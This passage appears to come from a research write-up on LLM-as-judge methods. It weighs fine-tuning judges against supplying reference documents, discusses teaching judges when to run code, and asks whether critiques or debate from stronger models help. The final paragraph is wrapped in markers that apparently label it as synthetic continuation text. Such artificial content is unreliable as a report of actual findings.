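Fine-tuning is a poor substitute for giving the judge a document it lacks, so a developer who has the document should supply it before considering training. Bridgewater's results suggest that training is more useful when the standard is hard to state.

Training can also teach a judge to use help. The larger TIR-Judge barely benefited from access to code until it learned in training when to run a program. Training that is too narrow can make a judge less able to use help, as apparently happened with the early judges that ignored instructions to reason before giving a verdict.

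Combining fine-tuning with critiques from a stronger model remains largely untested. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that judges might gain more from debates if developers fine-tuned them to judge debates. The gpt-oss-20B judge would be a good test case, since it checked the answer for itself in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but only 31% with one. Fine-tuning might well make it check more often when it has a critic. But its critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, so even a judge that checked every claim might gain little from the critiques.
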